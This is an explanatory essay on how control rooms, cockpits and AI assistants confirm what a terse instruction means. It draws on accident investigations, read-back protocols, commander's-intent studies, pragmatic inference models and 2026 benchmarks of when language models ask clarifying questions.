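On January 25, 1990, an Avianca flight from Colombia to New York's Kennedy airport ran out of fuel and crashed on Long Island, killing 73 of the 158 people aboard. Bad weather had backed up traffic, and controllers had kept the plane circling for more than an hour. When they announced a further delay, the first officer said he thought the plane needed "priority," but he didn't say "emergency." He added that the plane could circle for only about five more minutes and could no longer reach Boston, its alternate airport. A controller told the next control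 center about the five-minute limit, but not that the crew had asked for priority or could no longer reach Boston.

After a failed first attempt to land, the captain told the first officer to declare an emergency. But the crew told the tower "we're running out of fuel," according to an early letter from the US National Transportation Safety Board, *Safety Recommendation* (1990). The first officer then assured the captain that he had passed on the message. About two minutes later, a controller described a loop of some 15 miles back to the runway and asked whether that was "fine with you and your fuel." The first officer replied, "I guess so, thank you very much." The plane crashed about eight minutes later.

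The controller asked about the right thing, but a tired or deferential person could answer the question with a polite yes, as with "Line A, as usual?" in the tank example. "How many minutes of fuel do you have?" would have required a number, and the number would have made the emergency obvious even if no one said "emergency".

In NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1991), the probable cause is the crew's failure to manage their fuel and to tell controllers that they had a fuel emergency. That seems right as far as it goes. But a news report, *New Disclosure in Inquiry On Avianca Plane Crash* (1990), adds that another Avianca captain told investigators the company did not train crews to use specific words when asking for priority because of low fuel. The first officer may have believed that "priority" had conveyed the danger. The Board's full report, NTSB's *Avianca, the Airline of Columbia, Boeing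 707-321B, HK 2016, Fuel Exhaustion* (1991), also covers the airline's fuel planning and the way controllers managed the flow of traffic, so wording was only part of the problem. (Aviation and other industries have since adopted stricter rules for such messages, which the next section describes.)

### Piper Alpha, 1988: waiting for permission

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform in the North Sea. An explosion on the night of July 6, 1988, started a fire that destroyed it, and 167 people died. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry, which reported in 1990.

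The inquiry's account of the first explosion closely resembles the tank example. The day shift had taken a safety valve off a pump for maintenance and covered the opening with a metal plate. When the other pump stopped that night, the night crew, who didn't know the valve was missing, tried to start the pump under maintenance. Flammable liquid leaked out and ignited. Someone had done the paperwork for the valve, and the night crew would have learned it was missing by asking the right person or finding the right permit.

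The managers of the neighboring platforms, Claymore and Tartan, made the opposite mistake. Both platforms sent their oil ashore through a pipeline system they shared with Piper, and both kept pumping after the first explosion while their managers consulted superiors on shore. The pressure in the shared line helped to feed the fire. Piper had lost its radio room within minutes, so nobody there could tell the others to stop, and the managers treated the lack of an instruction to shut down as a reason to carry on.

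It is hard to think of an answer from shore that would have made it safer to keep pumping. The managers knew that Piper was on fire. Stopping would cost money but could be undone, while continuing might feed a fire on a platform with people aboard. Cullen's inquiry examined why they hesitated and found them poorly prepared for a major emergency on another platform. It is much less clear how many lives a prompt shutdown would have saved, because the pipelines already held a great deal of high-pressure gas and their rupture did much of the damage.

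When an AI stops to ask about tank 2, both drains stay shut and very little happens until the operator replies, but oil kept flowing while the manager on Claymore called Aberdeen. Asking can therefore be reasonable in the first case and dangerous in the second, even if the AI and the manager are equally unsure. The manager could have shut down first and called afterwards. That order won't suit all equipment, since stopping a cooling pump, for example, can be as dangerous as running the wrong one.

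### Misread displays in nuclear plants

These accidents are all at least 20 years old, and control rooms have since moved from dials and switches to screens. Xiao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Interface-Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms*, looked for misunderstandings between operators and their displays in 59 officially reported events at Chinese nuclear plants from 2021 to 2025. They classified 22 of the events (37 percent) as involving a problem with a display, label or control layout. In 19 of those 22, the problem led someone to depart from the procedure or compounded a fault in it. (The abstract gives 42.6 percent for the share with display problems, but that is the figure for the less serious class of events alone.)

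In one event, a procedure required an operator to check that a valve was closed before draining a system. The screen showed "O." On older instruments the operator had known, "O" usually meant closed, as in zero flow, but here it meant open. The operator started the drain and released water. The operator probably didn't think to ask, because the display seemed clear. The same is true of the KLM captain and, for most of the morning, of the board operator at Texas City. An AI that asks only when it feels unsure would also miss this kind of error.

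In another event, a technician asked a colleague for help but still cut the power to the wrong cabinet. The procedure listed the cabinet in bay E-07, but the plant had renumbered its bays without updating the procedure. The technician couldn't find E-07, and the colleague correctly said that the cabinet was now in E-09. The cabinets looked alike and some labels were out of date, and the technician cut the power in E-08. A correct answer is of limited use if the person or AI acting on it can't reliably identify the target.

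The study is more useful as a collection of such cases than as a measurement. Its main result is that the odds of a procedural fault were 2.35 times as high in events with a display problem as in events without one (19 of 22 events against 27 of 37). With so few events, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.57 to 9.68, so the data are compatible with a large effect, no effect, or an effect in the other direction. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the result isn't statistically significant, but their abstract omits that caveat. Despite the title, their tables place only 12 of the 59 events in a main control room, and many of the rest concern maintenance and installation work.

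They also ran an experiment in which six graduate students carried out 518 checks on a simulator with deliberately confusing names and layouts. The students made 22 errors, or about 4 percent, six of them by confusing similar names or codes. The researchers treat this as evidence that confusing displays cause mistakes, which is plausible. But they describe no comparison with a clearer display, so we can't tell how many of the 22 errors the confusing design caused.

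### Successful guesses leave no report

A more basic problem with all of this evidence is that investigators study cases where something has already gone wrong. When a controller correctly guesses what a pilot meant, or an operator correctly reads a cryptic log entry, there is nothing to investigate. Suppose that in nine out of ten accidents somebody had failed to ask an obvious question. If people also fail to ask one on nine out of ten uneventful shifts, the omission doesn't distinguish the bad shifts from the good ones.

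Texas City is a rare accident for which we have some of the missing cases, because BP's computers had recorded the unit's previous start-ups. In 15 of the 19 start-ups over five years, counting the fatal one, the liquid rose above the gauge's range, and in only one did both level and pressure stay within their limits. In two of the earlier start-ups, the pressure was high enough that the relief valves probably opened and released vapor. None of the 18 earlier start-ups led to a disaster, and BP investigated none of them. Someone who had seen only those 18 might have concluded that experienced operators were right to ignore the 50 percent rule. We still can't tell from this record how risky the habit is in general, because investigators examined this tower's history only after it had overflowed.

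The nuclear events have the same limitation. Xiao and colleagues point out that near-misses often go unreported, and they treat their percentages as lower bounds. That would be reasonable for the number of misunderstandings but not for the percentages, because the true share of display problems would be lower than 37 percent if the unreported near-misses mostly involved other problems.

Hindsight also makes the right question look easier to find than it was. The board operator at Texas City was running three units and could have asked about the log entry, the tanks, the silent alarm, the sight glass or any of a dozen other things. Most of the answers would have changed nothing. Accident reports are also bound to understate the drawbacks of asking, because nobody holds an inquiry when a crew loses twenty minutes to a needless question. Piper Alpha is an exception only because the delay happened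 during a disaster that had to be investigated anyway.

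## How do control rooms and cockpits check that an instruction was understood?

Grid control rooms, cockpits and nuclear plants don't rely on the listener to notice a misunderstanding. Their rules require a read-back, and the grid industry calls the full routine three-part communication. Suppose the night operator speaks to the AI over a headset and has already settled on the slower drain line:

1. Instruction: the operator says, "Drain tank 2 to sixty percent through line B."
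2. Read-back: the AI mishears the number and answers, "Drain tank 2 to sixteen percent through line B." It leaves the valve shut.
3. Confirmation or correction: the operator says, "Wrong. Six zero percent." The AI repeats the corrected instruction, the operator says, "Correct," and only then does the AI open the valve.

After the AI reads an instruction back, it has to wait for the operator's answer, because until then it can't tell whether what it heard matches what the operator said.

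### What the rules require

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid. Its *COM-002-4 Operating Personnel Communications Protocols* governs "operating instructions" between control rooms and field staff. *Communications*, which the Washington State utility SnoPUD provides for its crews, defines an operating instruction as a command from someone responsible for running the grid in real time to "change or preserve the state, status, output, or input" of equipment. "Leave line A shut" would therefore need a read-back as much as "open line B." "Could we use line A?" would not, because discussing options doesn't count as a command.

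FERC, the US energy regulator, approved the standard in *Communications Reliability Standards*, which also notes that companies must train their staff in the protocols and assess every year how well they follow them. Some companies had wanted to limit three-part communication to emergencies, but the drafters replied in NERC's *Consideration of Comments* that any operating instruction can put the grid at risk. One objection in NERC's *Comments Received* (2013) was that repeating an order could make a tense situation worse. In the version explained in NERC's *COM-002-4 Operating Personnel Communications Protocols Rationale and Technical Justification*, staff speak the same way in all conditions and only the enforcement differs in an emergency, so nobody has to decide whether the situation is an emergency before choosing how to talk.

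The Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA's) *Pilot Acknowledgment/Read Back* tells US air traffic controllers to make sure that pilots acknowledge every instruction and that whatever they read back is correct. The FAA tightened the rules for altitudes in 2008, in *Acknowledgement of Altitude Clearances and Altitude Read Back*, after a sudden rise in errors. Controllers usually answer a correct read-back with silence, so a pilot can't tell whether the controller confirmed it or wasn't listening.

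Nuclear sites use the three-part form. The US Department of Energy describes it in a 2009 handbook on human performance, which also gives advice on what to do when unsure.

| Setting | What the listener repeats | What happens if the instruction is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| North American grid | The instruction, though not necessarily word for word | The receiver asks the sender to give it again. If the receiver still doesn't understand, the sender tries something else |
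| US air traffic | At least the numbers, and any order to stop short of a runway | The pilot must ask the controller at once |
| US Department of Energy nuclear sites | The message, with equipment names exact | The listener asks. A worker who is still unsure pauses, makes the job safe and calls a supervisor |

The US federal regulation *Compliance with ATC clearances and instructions* requires pilots to ask when they are unsure of an instruction. An FAA interpretation describes this as a duty to resolve any confusion that pilots perceive. That duty wouldn't have helped the KLM captain at Tenerife, because he apparently didn't perceive any confusion.

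Aviation authorities have also fixed the meaning of some words. Since the Tenerife collision, controllers and pilots have used "take-off" only in messages that give or cancel permission to take off, and a crew reporting that it is ready says "departure" instead. Crews short of fuel now have set phrases, "minimum fuel" and "Mayday fuel," to use instead of a vague request for priority.

### How often read-backs fail

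Researchers have measured this by listening to recordings of air traffic control. *An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1993) and *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications from Kansas City* (Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues, 2017) cover planes at cruising altitude or climbing and descending between airports. *The Outcome of ATC Message Complexity on Pilot Readback Performance* (Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix, 2006) covers the busier airspace around large airports.

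| Study | Sample | Faulty read-backs | Errors the controller didn't correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardosi (1993) | 47 hours, 3,576 clearances | 27 (0.8%) | 3 of 27 |
| Prinzo and colleagues (2006) | About 50 hours, 11,159 messages | 688 (6.2%), containing 723 errors | 665 of 723 |
| Lennertz and colleagues (2017) | 10 hours, 1,169 clearances and instructions | 9 (0.8%) | 2 of 9 |

In Cardosi's sample, pilots read back between seven and eight of every thousand clearances incorrectly, and controllers missed the error in fewer than one of every thousand clearances. If each wrong read-back shows what the pilot was about to do, the routine caught nearly 90 percent of the misunderstandings that it could reveal. That figure probably overstates the routine's benefit, because some pilots only misspoke and others would have noticed the mistake themselves. None of these studies compared flights with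 and without read-backs.

The 2006 error rate is higher mostly because of how the researchers counted. Nearly two-thirds of the errors were omissions, such as a pilot saying "eight zero" without the word "heading." With more lenient scoring, the error rate fell from 6.2 to 1.3 percent. Controllers corrected only 8 of the 461 omissions, although the FAA tells them in *Pilot/Controller Roles and Responsibilities* to correct incomplete read-backs as well as wrong ones. They also left 90 of 128 wrong numbers uncorrected, which is harder to explain. Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix (2009) suggest in *The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity* that controllers may save corrections for errors that could affect safety or traffic. A controller can also see on radar whether a plane is going the right way. But a sound recording doesn't show whether a controller chose to let an error pass or missed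 it.

Software that checked read-backs would also have to judge which differences matter. *Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition* (Chen, Kopald and colleagues, 2017) proposes a system that compares each instruction with the pilot's reply. In 150 exchanges at New York's Kennedy airport, the researchers found that pilots sometimes reordered items or left out a turn that the airport's layout made obvious, and controllers accepted these replies. A checker that required a perfect match would raise needless alerts, much as an AI can ask needless questions.

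Few uncorrected read-back errors lead to danger. Chen and colleagues estimate one runway incursion (an aircraft on a runway without authorization) for every 163,000 such errors at US airport towers. They assume an error every hour on two frequencies at each of about 500 towers, around the clock. Many towers are quiet or closed at night, so the risk from each error is probably higher than they estimate, though still very small.

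In Cardosi's recordings, long clearances, those with five or more pieces of information, made up 4 percent of the total but produced 26 percent of the read-back errors. An AI that reads back a plan should probably confirm it in short parts, although these data concern how well pilots remember instructions, not how well operators check a reply.

Pilots asked for a repeat 51 times in the 1993 sample and 28 times in the 2017 sample, more often than they read something back wrongly. They made roughly one request every 20 to 55 minutes on a frequency, compared with one repair every 1.4 minutes in the family conversations that Dingemanse and colleagues recorded. The radio was in use only about a third of the time in the 2017 sample, so the difference is smaller per minute of talk. Crews in this disciplined, safety-critical job still ask routinely, and asking takes up little of their working day.

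### When the words match and the meaning is wrong

A correct read-back can confirm a wrong instruction. *Pilot-Controller Communication Errors* (Cardosi, Falzarano and Han, 1998) analyzed 386 reports of misunderstandings, filed voluntarily by pilots and controllers. In nearly all of one group of 73, the pilot correctly repeated what the controller had said, and the controller didn't notice having said the wrong thing. One controller gave a heading of 200 degrees instead of 050, heard the pilot repeat it, and missed the mistake. People mostly report errors that had consequences, so these reports show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

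Speaker and listener can also understand the same numbers differently. In another report, a controller told a pilot to turn to a heading of 270. The pilot answered, "OK, leaving 310 for 270." The controller took both numbers as headings, but the pilot meant altitudes and descended too close to another aircraft. When an AI reads back "sixty" for tank 2, it should add "percent level," in case the operator meant a flow rate.

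A mistake that both parties share is the hardest to catch. Suppose the operator says "line A," the AI repeats "line A," and the operator says "Correct." The exchange follows every rule above, but if neither of them has realized that someone is working in the receiving vessel, it also makes both more confident in a dangerous plan. Researchers can't count such cases from recordings, because the words contain no error.

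Lennertz and colleagues point out that text messages between controllers and pilots remove the risk of mishearing, but a controller can still send the wrong clearance and a pilot can misread the right one. An AI that has the operator's typed words gains almost nothing by repeating them. It should read back the details it has added, for example, "I'll open line A, which drains to the vessel that the log lists as under maintenance."

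In Chief Executive's *I Don't Know What I've Said*, a former US Army battalion commander describes how armies check that orders were understood. Subordinates first give a confirmation brief to show that they have understood the mission, and later a backbrief to explain how they plan to carry it out. Hearing the plan can reveal a bad assumption that a word-for-word repetition would not.

### Giving the purpose instead

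Read-backs work best when the person giving the instruction can foresee what the listener will face, which commanders often can't. Ryan's *Initiative and Intent* describes how, from the 18th century onward, fast, dispersed battles pushed armies to leave more decisions to subordinates. Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and the result the commander wants, so subordinates can change the method if the plan fails.

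The night operator might say, "I need room in tank 2 for the two o'clock batch, and nothing goes into an open vessel." An AI that knew this could choose line B without asking, and if line B was too slow, it could propose delaying the batch. The statement includes a stopping point, a deadline and a constraint, but not whether the vessel is open.

An intent statement loses its value if it dictates the method. In an example reproduced by Colorado Firecamp, a wildland firefighting school, a commander's long statement told each unit what to do. A unit that found a better way to achieve the same result would, according to the statement's wording, have failed to achieve the commander's intent.

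Lawrence Shattuck, a US Army officer, tested how well people act on a stated purpose in four active battalions. His paper *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence* gives the design and numbers, and Shattuck and Woods (2000) discuss the subject in a chapter, *Communication of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems*. Each battalion commander had a week to turn a brigade's order into a battalion order with a statement of intent. Four company commanders in each battalion then had a week to write their own orders, which they briefed back.

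Shattuck then gave the company commanders two unexpected situations. In one, a company couldn't carry out its task but could still serve the battalion's larger aim. In the other, the company had finished its task easily and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commanders said what they expected each company to do, then judged the company commanders' decisions.

Sixteen company commanders each faced two surprises, which gave 32 decisions. The battalion commanders accepted 17 of them (53 percent) as matching their intent. Shattuck found that three of the 17 matched only by luck, because the company commander had misread the situation. In three more, the battalion commander gave credit for thinking along the right lines, though the decision differed substantially from the intent. Excluding those six leaves 11 of the 32 decisions, or 34 percent.

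Conditions were favorable because the company commanders had the intent in writing and had explained their plans to its author. Shattuck also designed the surprises so that the statement held enough information to answer them. But the plans they had briefed back didn't cover these events. Those who matched began by working out where friendly and enemy forces were, consulted the intent statement, and recognized that they had to coordinate with neighboring units. Those who didn't match mostly ignored the statement. Some waited for more information, some stuck to their assigned task after it had stopped making sense, and some understood a term such as "delay" differently from their commander. Time served under that commander, which ranged from one week to 21 months, made no clear difference.

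The study was small and had no comparison group without an intent statement, so it can't show whether stating the intent helped. A match also doesn't mean that the decision was good. Still, the study is a reason not to assume that an AI will choose as the operator would just because the operator has explained the purpose. An AI can keep the statement in view at all times, which would address the most common failing, but it could still misunderstand the word "delay."

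### Settling gaps in advance

Operators can fill some gaps in their instructions before the shift begins by giving standing orders, which stay in force until someone withdraws them. Ships' captains, for instance, leave orders for the officer on watch to call them if another vessel comes closer than a set distance. At the chemical plant, the standing order "Never drain into a vessel with an open maintenance job" would supply the constraint missing from "Drop the level in tank 2."

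A standing order is of little use if the next instruction can override it without anyone noticing. Midwest Flyer's *Don't Accept a Clearance* describes an FAA ruling on a similar conflict, involving a single-engine Cessna Caravan flying over water. At the altitude the controller had assigned, the plane couldn't have glided to shore if its engine failed, which the regulations forbid. The FAA ruled that a clearance doesn't authorize a pilot to break a rule, so the plane's operator had to choose another route or request a different clearance. AVweb's *The Unflyable Clearance* notes that pilots can reply "unable." An AI told to use line A could also reply "unable" and cite the standing order.

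Some rules let people act against an instruction without asking first. US pilots may depart from a clearance in an emergency, or to follow a climb or descend command from the plane's collision-avoidance system. Everyone has to know which instruction takes priority. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew followed the controller's instruction and the other followed its collision-avoidance system.

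US offshore oil rules let any worker stop a job that poses an imminent danger, but only the person with ultimate authority on the platform can let it resume. Workers don't have to phone a superior first, as the managers near Piper Alpha did. The same rule would suit an AI on the night shift. It could shut either drain or cut the inflow without asking, but would need the operator's permission to open anything again. The plant would have to decide beforehand which stops are safe.

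Standing orders cover only situations that someone foresaw, and they depend on accurate records. If an outdated log causes the order about open vessels to block a safe line, the operator needs a way to release the line, preferably by having someone look at the vessel rather than by clicking "approve."

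## Can a machine infer intent from a terse instruction and its context?

Read-backs and standing orders still leave some interpreting to do. When an operator doesn't name a drain line, the AI has to judge which one the operator meant, and Grice's account doesn't specify how confident it should be. Cognitive scientists have since built models that assign probabilities to such judgments, and engineers have used versions of them in assistants that take actions. Large language models learn to fill gaps from ordinary text, without a separate step for it. In 2026 tests, some of these language models filled gaps readily but adjusted poorly to a speaker whose omissions couldn't be trusted.

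### Putting odds on an unstated meaning

The rational speech act model treats understanding as reasoning backward from the words to the meaning that probably produced them. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, describe three layers. An imaginary literal listener considers every meaning the words allow. A speaker chooses words that would lead this literal listener to the right meaning without costing too much effort. The actual listener then asks which meaning would have made such a speaker choose these words:

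P(meaning | words) ∝ P(meaning) × P(words | meaning)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to," so the listener multiplies the two terms for each meaning and scales the results to add up to 1. The first term is the prior, which is how likely the meaning was before anyone spoke. The second is how likely a sensible speaker with that meaning would be to choose those words:

P(words | meaning) ∝ exp(α × [log L(meaning | words) − cost(words)])

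L is the probability that the literal listener assigns to the meaning, and α is how reliably the speaker picks the best wording. When α is 1, the speaker chooses each wording with probability proportional to L, reduced for the effort the wording takes.

Suppose the AI gives line A a 90 percent chance because the crew nearly always uses it, and the operator knows this. Naming a line would remove all doubt and so score 1, but suppose the extra words halve that score to 0.5. For an operator who means line A, leaving the line out scores 0.9, so that operator leaves it out 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or 64 percent, of the time. For an operator who means line B, leaving it out scores only 0.1, so that operator does so 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or 17 percent, of the time.

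| | Line A | Line B |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Chance that the operator names no line | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| Product of the two | 0.579 | 0.017 |
| Probability after the instruction | 0.97 | 0.03 |

The omission raises the probability of line A from 90 to 97 percent, because an operator who wanted the unusual line would probably have said so. This increase depends on a shared default, which the example assumes because an operator who leaves out the line is usually relying on one. Many versions of the model instead have a literal listener with no preference between the meanings, and in those versions the probability would stay at 90 percent.

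For an operator who has read tonight's open log entry, line B is the default, and the same arithmetic would give a 97 percent probability that the operator means line B. If the AI thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the operator hasn't seen the entry, the probability that the operator means line A is 0.7 × 0.97 + 0.3 × 0.03, or about 69 percent. The operator's words and the crew's habit haven't changed, but the AI is less confident because it is unsure what the operator knows.

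Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) warn in *How to talk so AI will learn* that a listener with a wrong model of the speaker will draw wrong inferences. They reduced this risk by having the listener estimate an unknown fact about the speaker along with the meaning, much as the 69 percent figure allows for both kinds of operator. People also seem to keep separate estimates for separate speakers. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) describes an experiment in which listeners heard one speaker who favored "some" and another who favored "many," and came to expect each speaker's usage. An AI could similarly learn that one operator leaves out the line only when the log makes it unnecessary, while another just forgets it.

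According to *(RSA)²* (2025), the standard version of the model gives zero probability to any meaning that the literal words rule out. If the operator says "line A" by mistake but means line B, the AI could never infer line B, whatever the log shows. Scontras and colleagues note that words can have degrees of truth instead of being simply true or false, which would let a modeler allow a small chance of slips.

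The model also compares only the meanings and wordings on its list. For a drain with two lines the list is short, but nobody can write out every meaning an operator might intend. *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* (2026) has a language model generate the alternatives. In one of its test items, someone asks how a friend's performance went and is told only "Alex sang a song." The listener can infer that the performance was dull only by thinking of the praise the speaker could have offered.

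### From words to plans

*Unified Pragmatic Models for Generating and Following Instructions* (Fried, Andreas and Klein, 2017) extended this reasoning from single words to sequences of actions. In one example, a program is told to walk along a blue carpet and pass two objects. A program that took the words literally passed two objects but walked too far. One that reasoned about the speaker stopped earlier, because a person describing the longer route would have said to go to the sofa. Reasoning about the speaker improved the programs' accuracy in most test settings, by up to 10 percent.

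Those programs had only the instruction and the surroundings to go on, whereas a colleague in a control room also sees what the operator is doing. If the operator had just set up the manual valves on line B, hardly anyone would open line A. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built an assistant that uses both kinds of evidence. Their method, cooperative language-guided inverse plan search (CLIPS), works as follows:

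1. The assistant lists the goals the person might have and treats them as equally likely.
2. For each goal, it works out a plan for the person and itself together.
3. It gives more weight to goals whose plans fit what the person has done and said. A language model estimates how likely the person's words would be as a partial summary of each plan.
4. For each action it could take, it averages the remaining cost of reaching the goals, using those weights, and picks the action with the lowest expected cost.

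The assistant counts only the person's actions, not its own, as evidence of the person's plan. Otherwise it could take its own idleness as part of that plan and conclude that nobody needed its help.

One of the two test domains was a grid puzzle called Doors, Keys & Gems, in which a person wants one of four gems and a robot can fetch keys or unlock doors. In one problem, the person asks for one red key although reaching the gem takes two, and the robot picks up both. The other domain was VirtualHome, a simulated household with 6 to 12 possible tasks. In one of its problems, the person puts three plates on the table and asks for "the forks and knives," and the assistant has to infer that the person needs three of each.

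The researchers wrote 30 problems for the grid and 25 for the household. They gave grid problems to 100 people and to GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that could read images.

| | Probability given to the true goal, grid | Probability given to the true goal, household |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| CLIPS using only the words | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| CLIPS using only the actions | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| People | 0.67 | Not tested |
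| GPT-4V | 0.29 | Not tested |

A perfect score was impossible because some problems fitted several goals equally well. CLIPS still nearly always chose the right help on the grid. The words-only version took 1.26 times as many steps to finish, and the actions-only version took 1.68 times as many. The comparison with GPT-4V is out of date because its successors are much stronger, and GPT-4V was given only the last frame of each scene.

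An assistant that chooses the action with the best expected outcome may not act on the most likely reading of an instruction. When the person asked for a red door to be unlocked and there were two, CLIPS chose the one that led to both of the gems the person might want. For tank 2, suppose that wrongly using line A would do 100 times as much harm as wrongly using line B. Using line B would then have the lower expected harm unless the AI was more than 99 percent sure that the operator meant line A, so even the 97 percent in the first table would not be enough. In the tests, though, CLIPS was minimizing effort, such as extra steps, and neither domain involved anything like flooding a vessel with someone inside.

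The method also checks every goal on a fixed list. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say this stops working once there are too many goals, plans and possible commands. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) instead has a language model compare candidate sets of goals with the conversation so far, and has the agent act only on goals it is certain about.

CLIPS also assumes that the person is cooperative, plans fairly sensibly and can see everything that matters. An operator who forgot about the vessel doesn't meet the last condition. CLIPS also can't ask clarifying questions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues left them for later work, and *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) addresses them.

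### Build What I Mean

A language model has no separate component that works out the literal meaning first, and whether it goes beyond that meaning depends on the model and the task. On short constructed dialogues in *PILAPS*, a benchmark published in November 2026, eight models chose the intended meaning about 73 percent of the time in English and 69 percent in Chinese. Literal readings made up 79 percent of the errors in English and 66 percent in Chinese. In a control room, an AI that made this mistake would treat "Tank 2's looking high" as an observation and leave the level unchanged.

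Answering questions about what someone meant is different from relying on the answer. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would stop filling in missing details for a speaker whose omissions misled them. The models followed written instructions to build colored structures on a grid, replying with the coordinates of each block. In each session, two speakers gave 20 instructions each. Eight of each speaker's instructions were complete, six left out a color, and six left out a number of blocks.

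If someone asks for a red stack of three blocks and then for a yellow stack beside it, without giving the second stack's height, most people make it three blocks high too. One speaker, Pragmatic Pia, left out a detail only when this kind of default was right. The other, Literal Lisa, left out details just as often, but the default was right in only 4 of the 12 cases. After each attempt, the model saw the structure the speaker had wanted, so it could learn whose omissions to fill with the default.

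In the first experiment, the models couldn't ask questions but rated their certainty from 1 to 4. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 all used the default without being taught it. With Pia, GPT-5.1 did so in 98 percent of underspecified cases, Gemini in 89 percent and Claude in 92 percent. With Lisa, GPT-5.1 fell to 79 percent and Gemini to 70 percent because both began trying other colors and heights, while Claude stayed at 92 percent. GPT-5.1 also rated its certainty 0.6 points lower with Lisa than with Pia, compared with 0.28 for Gemini and 0.1 for Claude. Ratings for fully specified instructions stayed high with both speakers, so the models were less certain with Lisa only about what they had to infer.

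The second experiment, a benchmark called Build What I Mean, replaced the ratings with a choice. A correct structure earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 10. The model could ask one question per instruction for 5 points and would get a short, correct answer. The confidence at which asking pays follows from these numbers. If a model would guess right with probability p, then:

- guessing earns 10p − 10(1 − p), or 20p − 10, points on average
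- asking earns 10 − 5, or 5, points, if the model then builds correctly
- asking is better when 5 is more than 20p − 10, which is when p is below 0.75

The threshold depends on this game's scoring, and it drops if the model sometimes misplaces blocks. A model that builds correctly 95 percent of the time when it has every detail should ask only below 70 percent.

With Pia the default is always right, so asking wastes 5 points. With Lisa the default is right a third of the time, far below the threshold, so a model should ask at every gap once it has learned what she is like. The table compares the three models with three imaginary players who never misplace a block. Accuracy and the number of questions determine the points.

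| Player | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct structures | Points per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% | 184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% | 166 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% | 225 |
| Always uses the default | 0 | 0 | 80% | 240 |
| Asks at every gap | 12 | 12 | 100% | 280 |
| Asks only Lisa | 0 | 12 | 100% | 340 |

GPT-5.1 and Gemini both judged the speaker poorly, in opposite ways. GPT-5.1 asked only one question across all its sessions, while Gemini asked at nearly every gap, whoever was speaking. Asking made Gemini more accurate than GPT-5.1, but it lost so many points for its questions that it finished with a lower score. Claude asked Lisa only one more question per session than Pia.

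Some of the shortfall comes from building errors unrelated to asking. Gemini got an answer for almost every gap and still built about one structure in seven wrongly, so most of its mistakes must have been of this kind. GPT-5.1 also scored below a perfect builder who never asks. With only four sessions per model, Claude's one extra question is weak evidence. But the main result, that no model came close to asking Lisa often and Pia rarely, doesn't depend on such small differences.

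People who did the same building task asked questions more often when Lisa was speaking than when Pia was. Half of the 80 participants asked at least one question, and that half asked on 37 percent of Lisa's instructions and 27.5 percent of Pia's. They lost no points for asking, but they also got no answers, so their results are only loosely comparable with the models' results. The results still suggest that people also adapt only partly to the speaker.

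### Why doubt didn't turn into questions

GPT-5.1 is the clearest case, because its certainty fell the most with Lisa and it never asked her anything. The two experiments used separate sessions, so GPT-5.1 didn't state a doubt and then ignore it. It may never have assessed its certainty when it wasn't asked for a rating. A rating of 2 or 3 out of 4 also doesn't correspond to a fixed percentage, so we can't check it against the 75 percent threshold.

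The penalty for asking a question clearly had some effect. In a pilot without it, models asked at almost every gap, and Bila and colleagues added the 5-point penalty because unpenalized questions revealed so little. GPT-5.1 may have treated any penalty as a reason not to ask, without comparing it with the 20-point difference between a right and a wrong structure.

The models also seem to have misunderstood the problem with Lisa's instructions. When the researchers asked for a comparison of the speakers after the first experiment, the models described her instructions as less complete. Both speakers left out equally many details, but Lisa's omissions couldn't be filled in from context. A model that sees the problem as missing information has a reason to ask whenever information is missing, including when the speaker is Pia. An AI in a control room could make the same mistake by counting how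 often each operator leaves out the drain line. It would learn more by counting how often each operator corrected the line it chose.

Other researchers have found the same gap outside block building. In *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty*, Ali, Sieker and colleagues (2026) told three vision-language models to ask for clarification when they were unsure which object a speaker meant. Even in these simple games, the models often failed to ask suitable questions when they were uncertain.

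In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let models decline to answer exam questions and varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 times the reward for a right one. The models kept answering nearly everything as the penalty rose, even when the prompt told them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer. A sensible model would have declined far more often at the higher penalties.

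The researchers then used ordinary code, instead of the models, to decide whether to answer each question. The code compared the model's stated confidence with the threshold implied by the penalty and declined the question if the confidence was too low. On a set of very hard questions with high penalties, this improved the scores of all ten models. GPT-5 mini's score rose from −0.54 to −0.09 on a scale where declining every question scores zero. But all ten scores stayed below zero, so the models would have done better to decline everything. The code relied on the models' stated confidence, which was often very high for wrong answers. An AI that controls valves could use the same kind of external check, provided someone first tests how often the AI is right when it says it is 90 percent sure.

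### Do newer models do better?

All three companies have released newer models since the Build What I Mean experiment. Two later tests show whether models respond sensibly to what they must give up to get information, but they used different tasks, so they can't show how the newer models would treat Lisa.

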